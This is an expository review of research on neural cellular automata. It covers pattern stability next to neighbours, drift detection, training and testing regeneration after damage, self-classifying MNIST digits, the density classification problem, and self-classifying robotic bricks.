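These runs tested one pattern at a time. Zuo and colleagues also grew sixteen patterns on one grid, and the pool-trained models still produced them accurately. But the seeds were 72 cells apart and each pattern was only 40 cells wide, so the finished patterns did not touch.

Patterns that grow close together can break down. Stovold (2025), in *Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata*, describes tumour-like growths that sprout from the edge of one organism and begin to form new ones, as if someone had placed more seeds there. He tried to prevent this by adding a seventeenth channel, the identity layer, and trained three models to grow the same gecko:

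- In model A, the control, the extra channel had no target.
- In model B, every living cell had to hold the value 1.0 in it.
- In model C, every living cell had to copy the value in the seed, which was 0.0, 0.5 or 1.0 during training.

Each organism was trained alone and met another only in the test. Stovold varied the horizontal distance between two seeds, their vertical positions and the delay before the second seed appeared. This gave 560 combinations per model, or 1,680 pairs in total, and each pair ran for 1,000 steps. He compared the result with an ideal image of two intact geckos in their expected places.

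At a horizontal distance of 18 cells, the organisms rarely interacted and the models behaved similarly. At every shorter distance, the errors of model A varied much more than those of the other two. The table gives the effect sizes at the three shortest distances. Each effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one model has a larger error than a randomly chosen run of the other, so 0.5 means no difference.

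| Distance between seeds | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cells | 0.67 | 0.65 | not significant |
| 9 cells | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 6 cells | not significant | 0.66 | not significant |

These effects are small to medium. The identity layer makes breakdown less likely but does not rule it out. Its name is a little misleading, because both organisms in a model B pair carry the same value, so their cells cannot use it to tell the organisms apart. A fixed value in one channel was enough to improve stability, but the experiment does not show why.

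At a distance of nine cells, model C had larger errors than model B, partly because its organisms moved. In one run, two geckos grew into the same space, and after about 350 steps of contact one shifted away and kept its shape. In another run this took about 175 steps. Training had included neither movement nor a second organism. Model B organisms mostly stayed in place, though a few also moved. The measured error rises when a gecko moves, even if it is intact, but Stovold argues that such an organism is just as stable as one that stays still.

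Stovold also tested all nine combinations of the three identity values at one close spacing in model C. One organism moved away in seven of them, and in the other two the organism with the value 0.0 broke up. Tests on another 3,360 pairs confirmed that organisms with this value tended to have larger errors. Stovold suspects a training problem, such as requiring the network to output zeros.

The study's main weakness is that it includes only one trained model of each type. The 560 runs per model show how that model behaves from different starting positions, but a second training run of model B might turn out differently. The p-values, the smallest of which is 0.0000005, do not account for variation between training runs. The study does establish that a pattern that is stable alone can fail next to a copy of itself, so tests of a collective need to include the neighbours it will have in use.

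### An attention-based automaton

The architecture of the update rule can also affect stability. In *Attention-based Neural Cellular Automata*, Tesfaldet, Nowrouzezahrai and Pal (2022) built ViTCA, which uses attention over a 3×3 neighbourhood, and compared it with UNetCA, which has a convolutional update rule. They trained ViTCA to restore images with parts hidden or replaced by noise. Training used a pool of up to 1,024 states and rollouts of 8 to 32 steps, with iterations alternating between fresh inputs and stored states as starting points.

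After 2,784 updates, 87 times the longest training rollout, ViTCA still held a stable restored image, while UNetCA had diverged. This difference was hard to predict from their image quality after the standard 64 updates. At that point, UNetCA scored slightly higher on a set of satellite images, at 33.94 decibels against 33.80, where higher values mean a closer match.

In the damage test, Tesfaldet and colleagues twice replaced a patch half the grid's height and width with random values between −1 and 1. UNetCA diverged, but ViTCA remained stable even though it had not been trained on such damage.

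Attention alone does not guarantee stability. ViTCA's update rule has one attention block, and versions with two or three blocks diverged. The researchers had expected layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, to help keep the state under control, but the deeper versions also used it, and the researchers could not explain why they diverged. The comparison used example images and a single random seed, so it shows that a local attention rule can remain stable for thousands of steps, but not how often it will. ViTCA also had more parameters than UNetCA in the colour-image tests (92,500 versus 54,000), so attention was not the only difference.

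### How to detect drift

A drift test should run at least as long as the intended use. Zuo and colleagues recorded their models at steps 96, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. This schedule is practical because each recording after step 256 doubles the length of the run. These runs need no backpropagation, so they take far less memory than training.

Slow growth can escape even a long test. A disturbance of size δ that grows at a rate λ per step reaches a visible size d after about

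n = ln(d/δ) / λ

steps. Starting from 0.001, a disturbance takes about 460 steps to reach 0.1 if it grows by 1% per step, but about 4,600 if it grows by 0.1%. The second would still be below 0.1 at the end of a 4,096-step run. It therefore helps to run a slightly disturbed copy with the same random updates and measure whether the two states move apart.

This growth rate is only a warning sign, and a full rollout is still needed to determine whether a model retains its pattern. Five of the thirty models in the study had positive rates and still counted as retaining their pattern. Calculations from a single frozen state are even less useful, because the frozen rule enlarged deviations in at least one direction in all thirty models, including the 22 that retained their pattern.

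At each checkpoint, the experimenter should record the error on the visible channels, the number of living cells, the largest absolute value in any channel, the position of the pattern, and the size of the latest change in the hidden channels. The error of an empty grid is a useful baseline.

| Outcome | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Death | No living cells remain, and the error equals that of an empty grid |
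| Numerical divergence | The largest value keeps rising; Zuo and colleagues set the limit at 1,000 |
| Overgrowth | The number of living cells rises well above that of the target |
| Slow drift | The error rises from checkpoint to checkpoint while the pattern stays alive |
| Movement or rotation | The error is high, but falls when the target is shifted or turned to match |
| Wrong attractor | The state settles, but the error stays high |
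| Harmless oscillation | The hidden channels keep changing within a fixed range, and the error stays low |

The experimenter should repeat the test with several independently trained models. Two of the ten seed-only models in the study passed the lenient limit, and testing only one of those two would have made the training method look reliable.

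## Training repair and testing it on unfamiliar damage

Training with a sample pool makes a rule correct the small errors that build up in a finished pattern, but a missing tail is a much larger disturbance. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. Kvalsund and Stovold point out that a pattern can recover from every small error and still be fragile if its basin is narrow. In their third experiment of 2020, Mordvintsev and colleagues damaged patterns during training so that more states would lead back to the target.

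### Adding damage to the sample pool

The procedure adds one step to pool training. After drawing a batch of stored states and replacing the worst with a seed, the program erases a randomly placed circle in some of the others by setting all sixteen channels inside it to zero. The rule then runs for the usual 64 to 96 steps, and the program compares the result with the complete target. Any part of the hole that is still open increases the error, and backpropagation through time adjusts the rule to close it.

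In symbols, training on damaged states minimises

L<sub>repair</sub>(φ) = E[ L(F<sub>φ</sub><sup>T</sup>((1 − c)s)) ]

where s is a state from the pool, c is 1 inside the erased circle and 0 elsewhere, F<sub>φ</sub><sup>T</sup> stands for T updates with the rule, and L is the error on the visible channels. E is the average over the states, circles and rollout lengths that the program draws. Wounds that it never draws don't enter this average, so training gives no direct pressure to repair them.

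The sampling scheme determines which wounds the rule is trained on. If the program damages only the best states in each batch, the rule is trained mostly on wounds to finished patterns and little on wounds during growth. Healed patterns return to the pool, where the program may damage them again, so training can include repeated wounds at least 64 steps apart, but not a second wound that arrives before the first has closed.

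The program gives the cells no signal that damage has occurred, but local information can be enough to detect it. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), each cell of a three-dimensional shape had to detect whether its neighbours were damaged and, if so, in which of six directions. With information about which shape they belonged to, the cells exceeded 90% accuracy for every type of shape tested. They were trained to do this on labelled examples, so the result does not show that growing models compute the same thing.

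### How much damage training helps

Mordvintsev and colleagues compared three types of model. Growing models start every training rollout from the seed, persistent models train with a sample pool, and regenerating models train with both a sample pool and damage. Regenerating models were much better than the others at regrowing erased parts, especially when the damage was near the centre.

Zuo and colleagues measured the difference in ten models of each type. They damaged a circular region at step 96, ran the automaton for 80 more steps and computed a recovery score,

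R = 100 (E<sub>d</sub> − E<sub>final</sub>) / (E<sub>d</sub> − E<sub>pre</sub>)

from the errors before damage (E<sub>pre</sub>), immediately after it (E<sub>d</sub>) and at the end (E<sub>final</sub>). Full recovery gives 100%, no change gives 0, and a negative score means that the pattern got worse after the damage.

| Model type | Mean recovery, flower | Mean recovery, heart |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | −46% | −46% |
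| Persistent | −7% | 4% |
| Regenerating | 85% | 99% |

The persistent models recovered almost nothing on average, although some may have healed while others deteriorated. The growing models' scores are harder to interpret because these models drift away from the target even without damage, and the formula does not subtract that drift. Their scores also varied so much that the difference from the regenerating models was not statistically clear for the heart.

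Damage training made the undamaged pictures slightly less accurate. At step 96, the regenerating models' median error was about four times the persistent models' for the flower and nine times for the heart, though both were far below the limit of 0.02. Damage training can also change the design. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine about a pattern that could not keep its eyes stable under damage and grew a third as a kind of backup.

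Training for regeneration also greatly improves repair in three-dimensional structures. *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) describes automata that build working machines out of blocks. After losing half its body, a caterpillar machine regrew 99% of its blocks if its rule had been trained to regenerate, and 30% if it had not. Without that training, a tree regrew better than the machines did.

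### Repair without damage training

Mordvintsev first noticed repair when two butterfly patterns collided and one of them regrew a withered wing, which nobody had trained it to do. In *From Cells to Pixels*, Pajouheshgar, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a high-resolution pattern that also regrows after severe damage. Their training method includes a sample pool, random updates and regular returns to the seed, but no damage. The model runs an automaton on a grid 96 cells wide and uses a small decoder network to turn it into a picture 768 pixels wide. The decoder stores nothing and reads only the cells around each point, so any repair has to happen in the automaton.

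The creator of the online demo, posting as esychology in *Show HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, confirmed this and called the repair "a purely emergent phenomenon". The repair is also brittle, particularly when someone erases the centre. One user destroyed a kitten with five horizontal swipes of the eraser. Another erased the centre and saw the picture rebuild itself in a slightly different form, but two others reported that erasing enough of the centre usually made the picture collapse. These reports are anecdotal, but they match the weakness that Mordvintsev and colleagues had seen in models without damage training.

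The way the pattern grows may explain why its centre is vulnerable. The pattern spreads outward from a seed in the middle, so a lizard without a tail resembles a stage of growth that occurred many times during training, whereas a ring of tissue with an empty middle does not occur in normal growth. If this is right, repairing the edges partly repeats growth, and the rule was in effect trained to do it even though the training program never erased anything.

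### Holes larger than those in training

The most detailed measurements of wound size come from textures. In *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata*, Catrina, Plajer and Băicoianu (2026) trained single rules to produce four or eight textures each. A few channels in each cell, called its genome, hold a binary code for the texture the cell should form, so three channels are enough for eight textures.

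Without damage training, these automata filled holes with patches of the wrong textures. The same group had found in *Multi-Texture Synthesis through Signal Responsive Neural Cellular Automata* (2024) that automata with only one texture repaired themselves without such training. The genome is a likely reason for the difference, because the damage replaces whole cell states with random numbers and can leave a cell with the code of another texture. A single-texture rule has no other texture to switch to.

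To train repair, Catrina and colleagues randomised circles with a radius of 15 to 25 pixels in the two best states of every batch. They then tested wounds of five sizes, damaging the texture around step 100 and measuring it at step 500. The style distance in the table compares the statistics of image features regardless of position, whereas LPIPS compares the features at each position. Lower values are better for both.

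| Radius of damage, pixels | Style distance | LPIPS, whole image | LPIPS, damaged patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 1.385 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| 15–25 (used in training) | 1.373 | 0.222 | 0.031 |
| 25–35 | 1.472 | 0.241 | 0.072 |
| 35–45 | 1.643 | 0.278 | 0.068 |
| 45–55 | 1.945 | 0.330 | 0.070 |

Catrina and colleagues conclude that repair works for damage of up to 25 pixels, generalises well up to 35 and becomes unreliable beyond 45, where some textures settle into a degraded state. They also show a failure at 35 pixels.

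The whole-image scores would rise with wound size even if every repair looked perfect, because new texture never matches the old in every detail and a hole with a radius of 50 pixels covers more than six times the area of one with a radius of 20. The style distance is less sensitive to this problem, but it still rises by 42% between the trained range and the largest wounds. Inside the damaged patch, LPIPS more than doubles once the radius exceeds the trained range, then stays level. This suggests that fine detail degrades earlier than the visual impression.

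The researchers attribute the failures to holes too large for the cells to infer the missing texture from its surroundings. Timing may also contribute. If information moves one pixel per step, the middle of a 50-pixel hole receives nothing from the intact texture for about 50 steps, during which the random numbers there could form another pattern. In the largest training hole, the wait is only 25 steps.

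Damage training had almost no effect on the quality of undamaged textures, unlike in the flower and heart models. The textures' style distance was 2.848 with damage training and 2.839 without it.

Catrina and colleagues also joined different textures on one grid, a technique they call grafting. They either started different regions with different genomes or copied a patch from one running automaton into another. Neither method required retraining, and many of the borders looked smooth. Over long runs, however, the borders moved, and the more stable texture could spread into the other's region, although larger grids reduced this drift. The automaton restored a border after a small wound. After a large one, the texture could look convincing everywhere even though the border had moved, because cells have no information about their position on the grid.

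### Particles that can be cut and clumped

The cells in Kim, Pajouheshgar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Particle Automata*, are particles that can move. Particle i has a position x<sub>i</sub> and a state S<sub>i</sub>, and a shared network changes both:

x<sub>i</sub> ← x<sub>i</sub> + δΔx<sub>i</sub>

S<sub>i</sub> ← S<sub>i</sub> + δΔS<sub>i</sub>

Here δ is the same random on-off factor as in the original asynchronous update. The network's inputs are the particle's own state, a weighted average of the states within a fixed radius, the slope of those states, and the direction of increasing particle density. The network has about 11,000 parameters and arranges 4,096 particles into an emoji.

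Training used one type of damage. Whenever the program took a state from the pool, it picked a random particle and set the states of all particles around it to zero, leaving their positions unchanged. Kim and colleagues tested this damage and two other types, cutting through the shape and pulling particles together into a clump. The shape recovered in all three cases. This is strong evidence that the model generalises, because cuts and clumps change the particles' positions, which the training damage never did.

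But the evidence is example pictures without success rates, and clumps may be less unfamiliar than they seem. Every pattern starts as a compact ball of particles that has to spread out into the target, so the rule learns to move particles out of crowded places even without damage. Particles also cannot split or merge, so if an experimenter removed a third of them, the rest could at best form a sparser version of the shape. Kim and colleagues did find that the rule degrades gracefully when a run starts with fewer particles.

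### Noise, added tissue and moved parts

*Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) tested two kinds of damage on grown emojis: removing a block of 5×5 or 10×10 pixels, and adding random noise to a percentage of pixels across the image. After up to 100 steps of recovery, the error was much higher for the noise than for the missing blocks. Missing blocks are easy to recognise because they are empty, whereas noise leaves living cells with misleading contents. But the noise was also spread over the whole image, leaving less intact tissue to copy from, which could also explain the higher error.

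The model in *MetaLearnNCA* (2026) stores what it has learned about a classification task in a grid of 28×28 cells with 24 channels each. The experimenters wrote random numbers into every channel of circular patches with a radius of four cells, each covering about 6.4% of the grid. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 93.4% with one patch and 81.8% with two. Results also varied much more between runs with two patches, and adding more pushed accuracy towards chance. The test measures how well the system works despite damage, but it does not show whether the damaged cells regained their original contents.

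Architecture may also affect how well an automaton tolerates unfamiliar noise. The attention-based automaton of Tesfaldet and colleagues withstood random patches that made a convolutional one diverge.

Added tissue can do more harm than missing tissue, as the block in the Game of Life and Stovold's neighbouring geckos show. Results are mixed when parts are moved. Particle automata recovered from clumping, but Google Research's lizard did not survive a 90-degree turn.

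Evidence on timing is more encouraging. Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos recovered from damage inflicted after thousands of steps. According to *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), maze-solving automata repaired paths after damage at step 6,000, on grids larger than any in training. There is little evidence on rapidly repeated wounds beyond the kitten.

### A general attractor or practised repairs

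These results could mean that repair is a general property of the attractor. The rule would then pull many states towards the target, whatever disturbed them, and damage training would widen the basin of attraction in every direction. Alternatively, the rule may interpolate between the disturbances used in training, in which case it can repair new wounds that resemble them but others only by luck. Both readings are compatible with an attractor, but they imply different shapes for its basin.

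Repair without damage training and the cuts in the particle automata both favour the general reading. Risi's explanation in Quanta Magazine is that random updates make training unpredictable, so training has to produce a rule that can cope with disturbances. Repair doesn't require random updates, though, because Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos healed the types of wounds they were trained on without them.

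The controlled comparisons favour interpolation. The persistent models of Zuo and colleagues were the best at shrinking small noise but did not repair holes, so a strong pull towards the target is not enough for healing. The regenerating models did repair holes, although over 64 steps they reduced small noise only to about 60% of its size for the flower and let it grow slightly for the heart, with wide variation between models. Resisting small errors and repairing large wounds are evidently different abilities, and repair improved when it was part of training. The caterpillar result and the loss of detail when wounds slightly exceeded the trained size also favour interpolation.

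For growing pictures, the better default assumption is therefore that the cells interpolate between cases covered in training, including ordinary growth. Single textures are an exception because any correct patch is acceptable anywhere, so the cells can fill a hole without information about which part of a body is missing. Particle automata provide the main evidence against this view, but that evidence is inconclusive without success rates.

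### A test with held-out damage

A fair test separates training damage from test damage before training begins. Suppose the target is 40 cells wide and the training circles have a radius of 5 to 10 cells, all in the left half of a finished pattern. The following damages are then unfamiliar:

| Test damage | What is new |
|---|---|
| Erase a circle of radius 8 in the right half | Place |
| Erase a circle of radius 15 | Size |
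| Erase a strip 5 cells wide and 40 long, about the area of a radius-8 circle | Shape |
| Erase a circle of radius 8 at step 30, during growth | Timing |
| Erase five circles of radius 8, 15 steps apart | Repetition |
| Put random numbers into the hidden channels within radius 8 | Hidden noise |
| Copy a leg and attach it to the back | Added tissue |
| Cut out a patch and put it back five cells away | Moved part |

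In each row, the other features should stay as close to training as possible, so the circles in the rows on timing and repetition belong in the left half. The experimenter runs a damaged and an undamaged copy with the same random updates and plots the excess error,

D(τ) = E<sub>damaged</sub>(τ) − E<sub>clean</sub>(τ)

against τ, the number of steps since the last damage. Subtracting the clean copy's error removes ordinary drift. Dividing by D(0) would turn this into a recovery score, but hidden noise leaves the colours unchanged at first, so D(0) would be zero. The excess error itself works for every row. Useful recording times are 0, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 1,000 and 4,000 steps. The early ones show how fast the wound closes, and the late ones catch patterns that heal and then collapse or turn into something else, like the blue gecko that healed green.

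The test needs three controls. The first damages a circle in the left half, as in training, to show how well the rule repairs familiar damage. The second uses persistent models with the same architecture and training time to show how much repair occurs without damage training. The third matches the severity of different kinds of damage, for example by changing the full cell states by the same total amount. Without it, noise in the hidden channels might seem easier to repair than erasure only because the experimenter added too little noise.

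The experimenter should also set the criterion for success before the test. For a picture like the flower, where erasing the whole picture gives an error of 0.06, a repair could count as successful if D falls below 0.001 within twice the time needed to repair a familiar circle of damage and is still below that at 4,000 steps. At least ten independently trained models should take the test. Even if all ten succeed, the true success rate could be as low as 74% (one-sided 95% confidence bound).

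Success on the first five rows would show that the rule can fill unfamiliar holes, but only success on the last three would show that it can repair other kinds of damage. If recovery depends mainly on the size of the disturbance and hardly on its kind, that supports the general attractor explanation. If recovery drops sharply at the edge of the training range, or fails for one kind of damage but not for others of equal severity, that supports the interpolation explanation. If the persistent models pass a row as often as the regenerating ones, damage training does not explain success on that row.

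## Getting cells to agree on what they form together

A grown picture can still look right if a few of its cells are the wrong colour. Classification is stricter, because every cell has to give the same answer although each perceives only a small part of the image. In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, Randazzo and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Living cells fill the strokes of a digit, communicate only with their immediate neighbours, and must all output the digit's label.

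### How the digit cells work

A cell is living if its pixel's brightness is above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Living cells run the rule, and the others stay inactive. Each living cell has 20 channels. One holds the pixel's brightness, which the rule cannot change. The rule can change the other 19, which are nine hidden channels and ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The cell's label is the digit with the highest output. Neighbours perceive the outputs as well as the hidden channels, so cells communicate partly through their current classifications.

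The update rule has fewer than 25,000 parameters. It uses learned 3×3 filters, which worked better here than fixed Sobel filters. Cells have no information about their position on the grid, but the filters give them a shared up, down, left and right, which they need to tell a 6 from a 9.

Since only living cells compute, signals can travel only along the strokes. The two ends of a 3 may be close together in the image, but a signal from one to the other has to travel along both curves. If a piece of the digit is detached, its cells receive no signals from the rest. The researchers left such images in the data, so even a very good rule would misclassify some cells.

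Training used a sample pool and measured the error after 20 steps. The program changed the digit in the middle of a run instead of damaging it. It erased the cells outside the new digit, brought the missing ones to life, and left the states unchanged where the two digits overlapped. The overlapping cells still output the old label, and the rule had to learn to correct them. Without such changes, the rule could have solved the task with a single wave of signals from the edges inwards and back out, after which the cells would no longer need to respond to anything.

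In the test, each digit ran for 200 steps, changed into another and ran for 200 more. Accuracy dropped briefly after the change and then recovered.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Randazzo and colleagues noticed that in many digits, a few cells kept switching between labels. Average accuracy, the mean percentage of cells with the correct label, barely showed this, falling only from a peak of 96.2% at step 80 to 95.3% at step 200. They therefore also measured total agreement, the share of digits in which all cells give the same answer, which peaked at 77.9% and fell to 66.2% by step 200.

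The two measures can differ so much because a single dissenting cell is enough to break total agreement. Suppose an experimenter tests many digits of 100 cells each, and 4% of all cells are wrong:

| Where the wrong cells are | Average accuracy | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four in every digit | 96% | 0% |
| Scattered independently at random | 96% | about 2% |
| All in 4% of the digits, where every cell gives the same wrong label | 96% | 100% |

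The measured result lies between these cases. All the disagreement was in about a third of the digits, and on average at most 14% of the cells in those digits can have been wrong. The last row also shows that total agreement counts unanimous errors as successes. An experimenter should therefore report both measures, or the share of digits in which every cell is correct.

### How the loss function affects agreement

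The flickering models were trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If z<sub>k</sub> is a cell's output for digit k and y is the correct digit, the loss for that cell is

L = −log( e<sup>z<sub>y</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>z<sub>k</sub></sup> )

This loss keeps falling as the correct output rises above the others, so training never stops pushing that output upwards. Squared error instead has fixed targets of 1 for the correct output and 0 for the rest. The table compares the two losses for a cell whose nine wrong outputs are all 0.

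| Output for the correct digit | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 81 |
| 20 | 0.00000002 | 361 |

Cross-entropy also stays the same if all ten outputs rise by the same amount, so two cells can be equally confident in the same label while holding very different numbers. This is harmless in an ordinary classifier, which uses the outputs only to pick the highest, but in the automaton each cell's neighbours receive its outputs as input at every step. If the outputs keep growing, the rule eventually receives numbers far larger than those on which it learned to keep the cells in agreement.

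Measurements of the cell states fit this explanation. With cross-entropy, the average size of the numbers in the cells kept rising, and the updates stayed roughly the same size even after most cells had agreed. With squared error, the states levelled off and the updates shrank towards zero. The researchers also trained a squared-error version with small random noise (standard deviation 0.02) added to every update.

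| Training | Accuracy at step 200 | Highest total agreement | Total agreement at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.3% | 77.9% | 66.2% |
| Squared error | 94.7% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| Squared error with noise | 95.3% | 88.2% | 88.1% |

Cross-entropy and squared error with noise have the same average accuracy at step 200, but their total agreement differs by almost 22 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from changing the loss. The three-point gain from noise is less certain, because the article gives no results from repeated training runs. The measurements are consistent with the hypothesis that growing outputs also drive up the hidden channels, but they don't confirm it.

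### Unfamiliar handwriting and joined digits

The trained cells also had to classify digits that people drew in an online demo. They coped with thicker lines and moderate changes in size, and when someone turned a 6 into an 8, they switched to the new label. They failed on some ways of writing 1 and 9, probably because MNIST contains too few examples of those styles. In these cases the cells often oscillated between two labels. An ordinary image classifier would give one fixed wrong answer, but a test of these cells at a single step could record a success, a failure or a split, depending on the step chosen.

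Total agreement is the wrong measure of success for shapes made by joining two digits, because no single label is correct. In a combined 3 and 5, the label 3 dominated. The cells in a combined 8 and 9 arguably came closest to a good answer. They did not agree on one label, but settled into an oscillation in which parts of both digits had the correct label. A combined 6 and 9 also oscillated, but the cells in the 6 output 4.

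### Why no two-state rule always finds the majority

In the majority task on a ring, also called density classification, all cells must end at the more common starting value. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, 2011) gives a short proof that no two-state rule can always succeed.

Suppose a perfect rule exists in which each cell reads three neighbours on either side. Suppose also that it turns some ring of nine cells with five ones into a ring with six. An opponent can then build a larger ring on which it fails:

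1. Join 100 copies of the nine-cell pattern and add 101 zeros. This ring has 500 ones and 501 zeros, so the correct answer is 0.
2. Apply the rule once. Nearly all cells in the copies read the same neighbourhoods as on the small ring, so each copy gains a one. Only three cells at each end of the chain read something different, which leaves at least 594 ones.
3. Ones are now in the majority. The cells store nothing except their present values, so a perfect rule has to treat this state like any other starting state and take every cell to 1. That is the wrong answer for the original ring.

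Similar constructions rule out every other gain or loss of ones. A perfect rule would therefore have to keep the number of ones constant, but then it could never turn a mixed ring into all ones or all zeros. The argument also covers grids of any dimension and rules that make random choices, since a perfect rule can have no chance of a wrong result.

Changing one of the proof's conditions makes the task easier. *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* reports that random rules on a ring can make the probability of error as small as desired, though never zero.

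The 2016 paper combines a rule that spaces the 1s apart with local majority voting on a two-dimensional grid. This combination only partially solves the task.

*Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* shows that two simple rules applied in sequence can solve the task perfectly. Under the first, the "traffic rule", each 1 moves a step to the right if the next cell holds a 0, like a car on a ring road. This spreads the 1s out without changing their number. If they are in the minority, eventually no two are adjacent, and the second rule, a majority vote among each cell and its two neighbours, then removes them. But all cells have to switch rules at the same time, after a number of steps that depends on the size of the ring, and this requires something like an outside clock.

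Cells with more than two states can solve the density classification problem with a single rule. Briceño (2013), in *Solving the density classification problem*, designed one that succeeds every time on systems of any size. It combines diffusion, which evens out differences between neighbours, with a weak push towards 0 or 1. On a ring of 101 cells with 51 ones, perfect averaging would bring every cell to about 0.505, which is above one half, so the push would move them all to 1. NCA cells also hold continuous numbers, so the impossibility proof for two-state cells does not apply to them.

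Other solutions give up locality. Balbi, Perrot and colleagues (2026), in *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem*, kept two states and simple majority voting but changed which other cells each cell reads. In one of their networks, a single cell reads all the others and its answer passes along a chain. In another, every cell reads all but two. They do not yet know whether networks of growing size can solve the task if the number of inputs per cell stays fixed.

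Suppose each cell on an infinite grid starts at random as a one or a zero, with one value more likely than the other. Bušić and colleagues proved that majority voting leads the cells to agree on the more likely value if the rule has a built-in direction, with each cell reading only itself, the cell above and the cell to the right. Voting among a cell and all four of its neighbours fails, because a two-by-two square of ones surrounded by zeros never changes. Under the directional rule, that square loses its upper right corner in the first step, two more cells in the second and the last one in the third.

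### Cells that misread each other

The cells in all these systems read each other's signals in the same way. In *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, Singh (2026) used the majority task to study cells that read them differently. The main experiments use a ring of 50 cells with eight channels each. One channel holds the cell's vote, which starts at +3 for a one and −3 for a zero, and the other seven are hidden. Each cell reads its two neighbours, and a shared rule with about 2,200 parameters updates all cells at once. Between 35% and 65% of the cells start as ones, with near ties excluded.

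A block of neighbouring cells forms a minority with its own "language". When a cell reads a neighbour from the other group, the neighbour's hidden channels pass through the translation

T(d) = (1 − d)I + dM

where I leaves the channels unchanged, M shuffles them in a fixed random order, and d is the distance between the languages. Suppose M swaps two channels that hold 0.8 and −0.4:

| Distance d | First channel as read | Second channel as read |
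|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

At a distance d of 1, the message is complete but in the wrong order. At 0.5, the difference between these two channels is lost, so d changes both how scrambled a message is and how much information it retains.

Cells also read votes from the other group with the opposite sign. Singh added this because the cells could otherwise rely on readable votes, and distance would then disrupt little. The reversal makes the results harder to interpret, because a reversed vote is false information and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the scrambled hidden channels. A control with scrambled channels and readable votes would separate the two effects.

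Singh first trained models in which all cells shared a language, then tested them with a foreign minority of 30%. The time until at least 95% of cells shared a vote rose with distance, and faster at larger distances, while accuracy fell only slightly. Disagreement lasted longest around the minority block, and the two groups' final votes differed a little without splitting into opposing camps. Each point averages 4,800 runs from five trained models. The size of the minority had no clear effect, and the main findings also held on a two-dimensional grid.

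The digit experiments give reason to be cautious about these measures. A ring of 50 cells can reach the 95% threshold while two cells still disagree with the rest, or when the cells agree on the wrong answer. Singh defines a stricter measure, the share of runs in which every cell is correct, but bases the main conclusions on average accuracy and time.

Singh also compared rings of 20 to 120 cells, with a minority of 25% and a distance of 0.8. Larger rings took longer even without a second language, but the delay caused by the second language also grew. Singh concludes that this delay compounds with group size. The growth alone is not enough to show that, because a constant percentage slowdown would also produce it. If mixed groups always took 20% longer, the delay would be 4 steps for a task of 20 steps and 20 steps for a task of 100.

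Varied training removed most of the problem. Singh trained a second type of model with distances drawn at random between 0 and 1 and minorities of up to half the ring. Its accuracy was higher overall and stayed almost flat as distance increased, though the advantage was modest. Singh describes this as robustness to mismatches that the model had not specifically met, but training covered the whole range of distances and used the same shuffle M as the test. The result therefore resembles a repair test that uses the kinds of damage seen in training. Testing the trained rule with a new shuffle would show whether it can cope with an unfamiliar kind of mismatch.

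### Bricks that identify the object they form

Physical cells have to agree over unreliable connections. *Physical Neural Cellular Automata for 2D Shape Classification* (Walker, Palm and colleagues, 2022) dealt with flat shapes. *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (Rodrigo Moreno, Andres Faina and colleagues, accepted by *Nature Communications* in 2026) extended the idea to three dimensions. Each brick is a cube with a small processor, a light that shows its current label, and connectors on all six faces. It exchanges messages only with the bricks attached to it.

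A brick's state has 28 numbers: one that marks the brick as living, 20 hidden channels, and seven outputs for the possible objects. The rule was trained in simulation on 487 shapes, with a cross-entropy loss and 60 to 120 steps per run. Unlike the digit rule, it limits each update to between −1 and 1, which prevents sudden jumps, but the outputs can still grow over many steps.

The simulated bricks reached an accuracy of 98.97%. The table also includes a separate experiment in which the damage-detecting models, which receive the target shape as an input, had to rebuild an object from a small cluster of bricks. The program added bricks wherever their output indicated a missing neighbour.

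| Object | Training shapes | Classification accuracy | Rebuilding accuracy, 20 hidden channels | Rebuilding accuracy, 128 hidden channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 125 | 99.66% | 57% | 92% |
| Boat | 114 | 99.27% | 68% | 95% |
| Plane | 103 | 99.54% | 48% | 91% |
| Guitar | 68 | 96.98% | 23% | 67% |
| Chair | 61 | 99.71% | 53% | 93% |
| Car | 10 | 98.6% | 63% | 93% |
| House | 6 | 85.04% | 21% | 64% |

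The classification figures come from the training shapes, so they do not measure how well the rule handles new objects. A small separate test suggests that it can handle some. The bricks correctly classified a table with five shortened legs in odd places, a boat with its bridge moved off centre and a smaller plane, but labelled a smaller table as a chair.

The team then copied the trained rule to real bricks and built a plane, a boat, a guitar of 26 bricks and a round table of 197. In three runs per object, every brick ended with the correct label. The examples shown agreed within 23 cycles, or about 70 seconds, and kept the label until the test ended after three minutes. Total agreement on the correct label is a stricter result than the accuracy in simulation, but it covers only four objects. The real bricks also updated every cycle, without random skipping, so the repeated runs mainly test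 the hardware and its connections.

According to Sakana AI's *Smart Cellular Bricks*, later simulations extended the method to objects of more than 18,000 bricks, although larger and more complex shapes needed larger networks. A single model trained to classify shapes and detect damage reached 98.9% accuracy in classification and 94.8% in damage detection.

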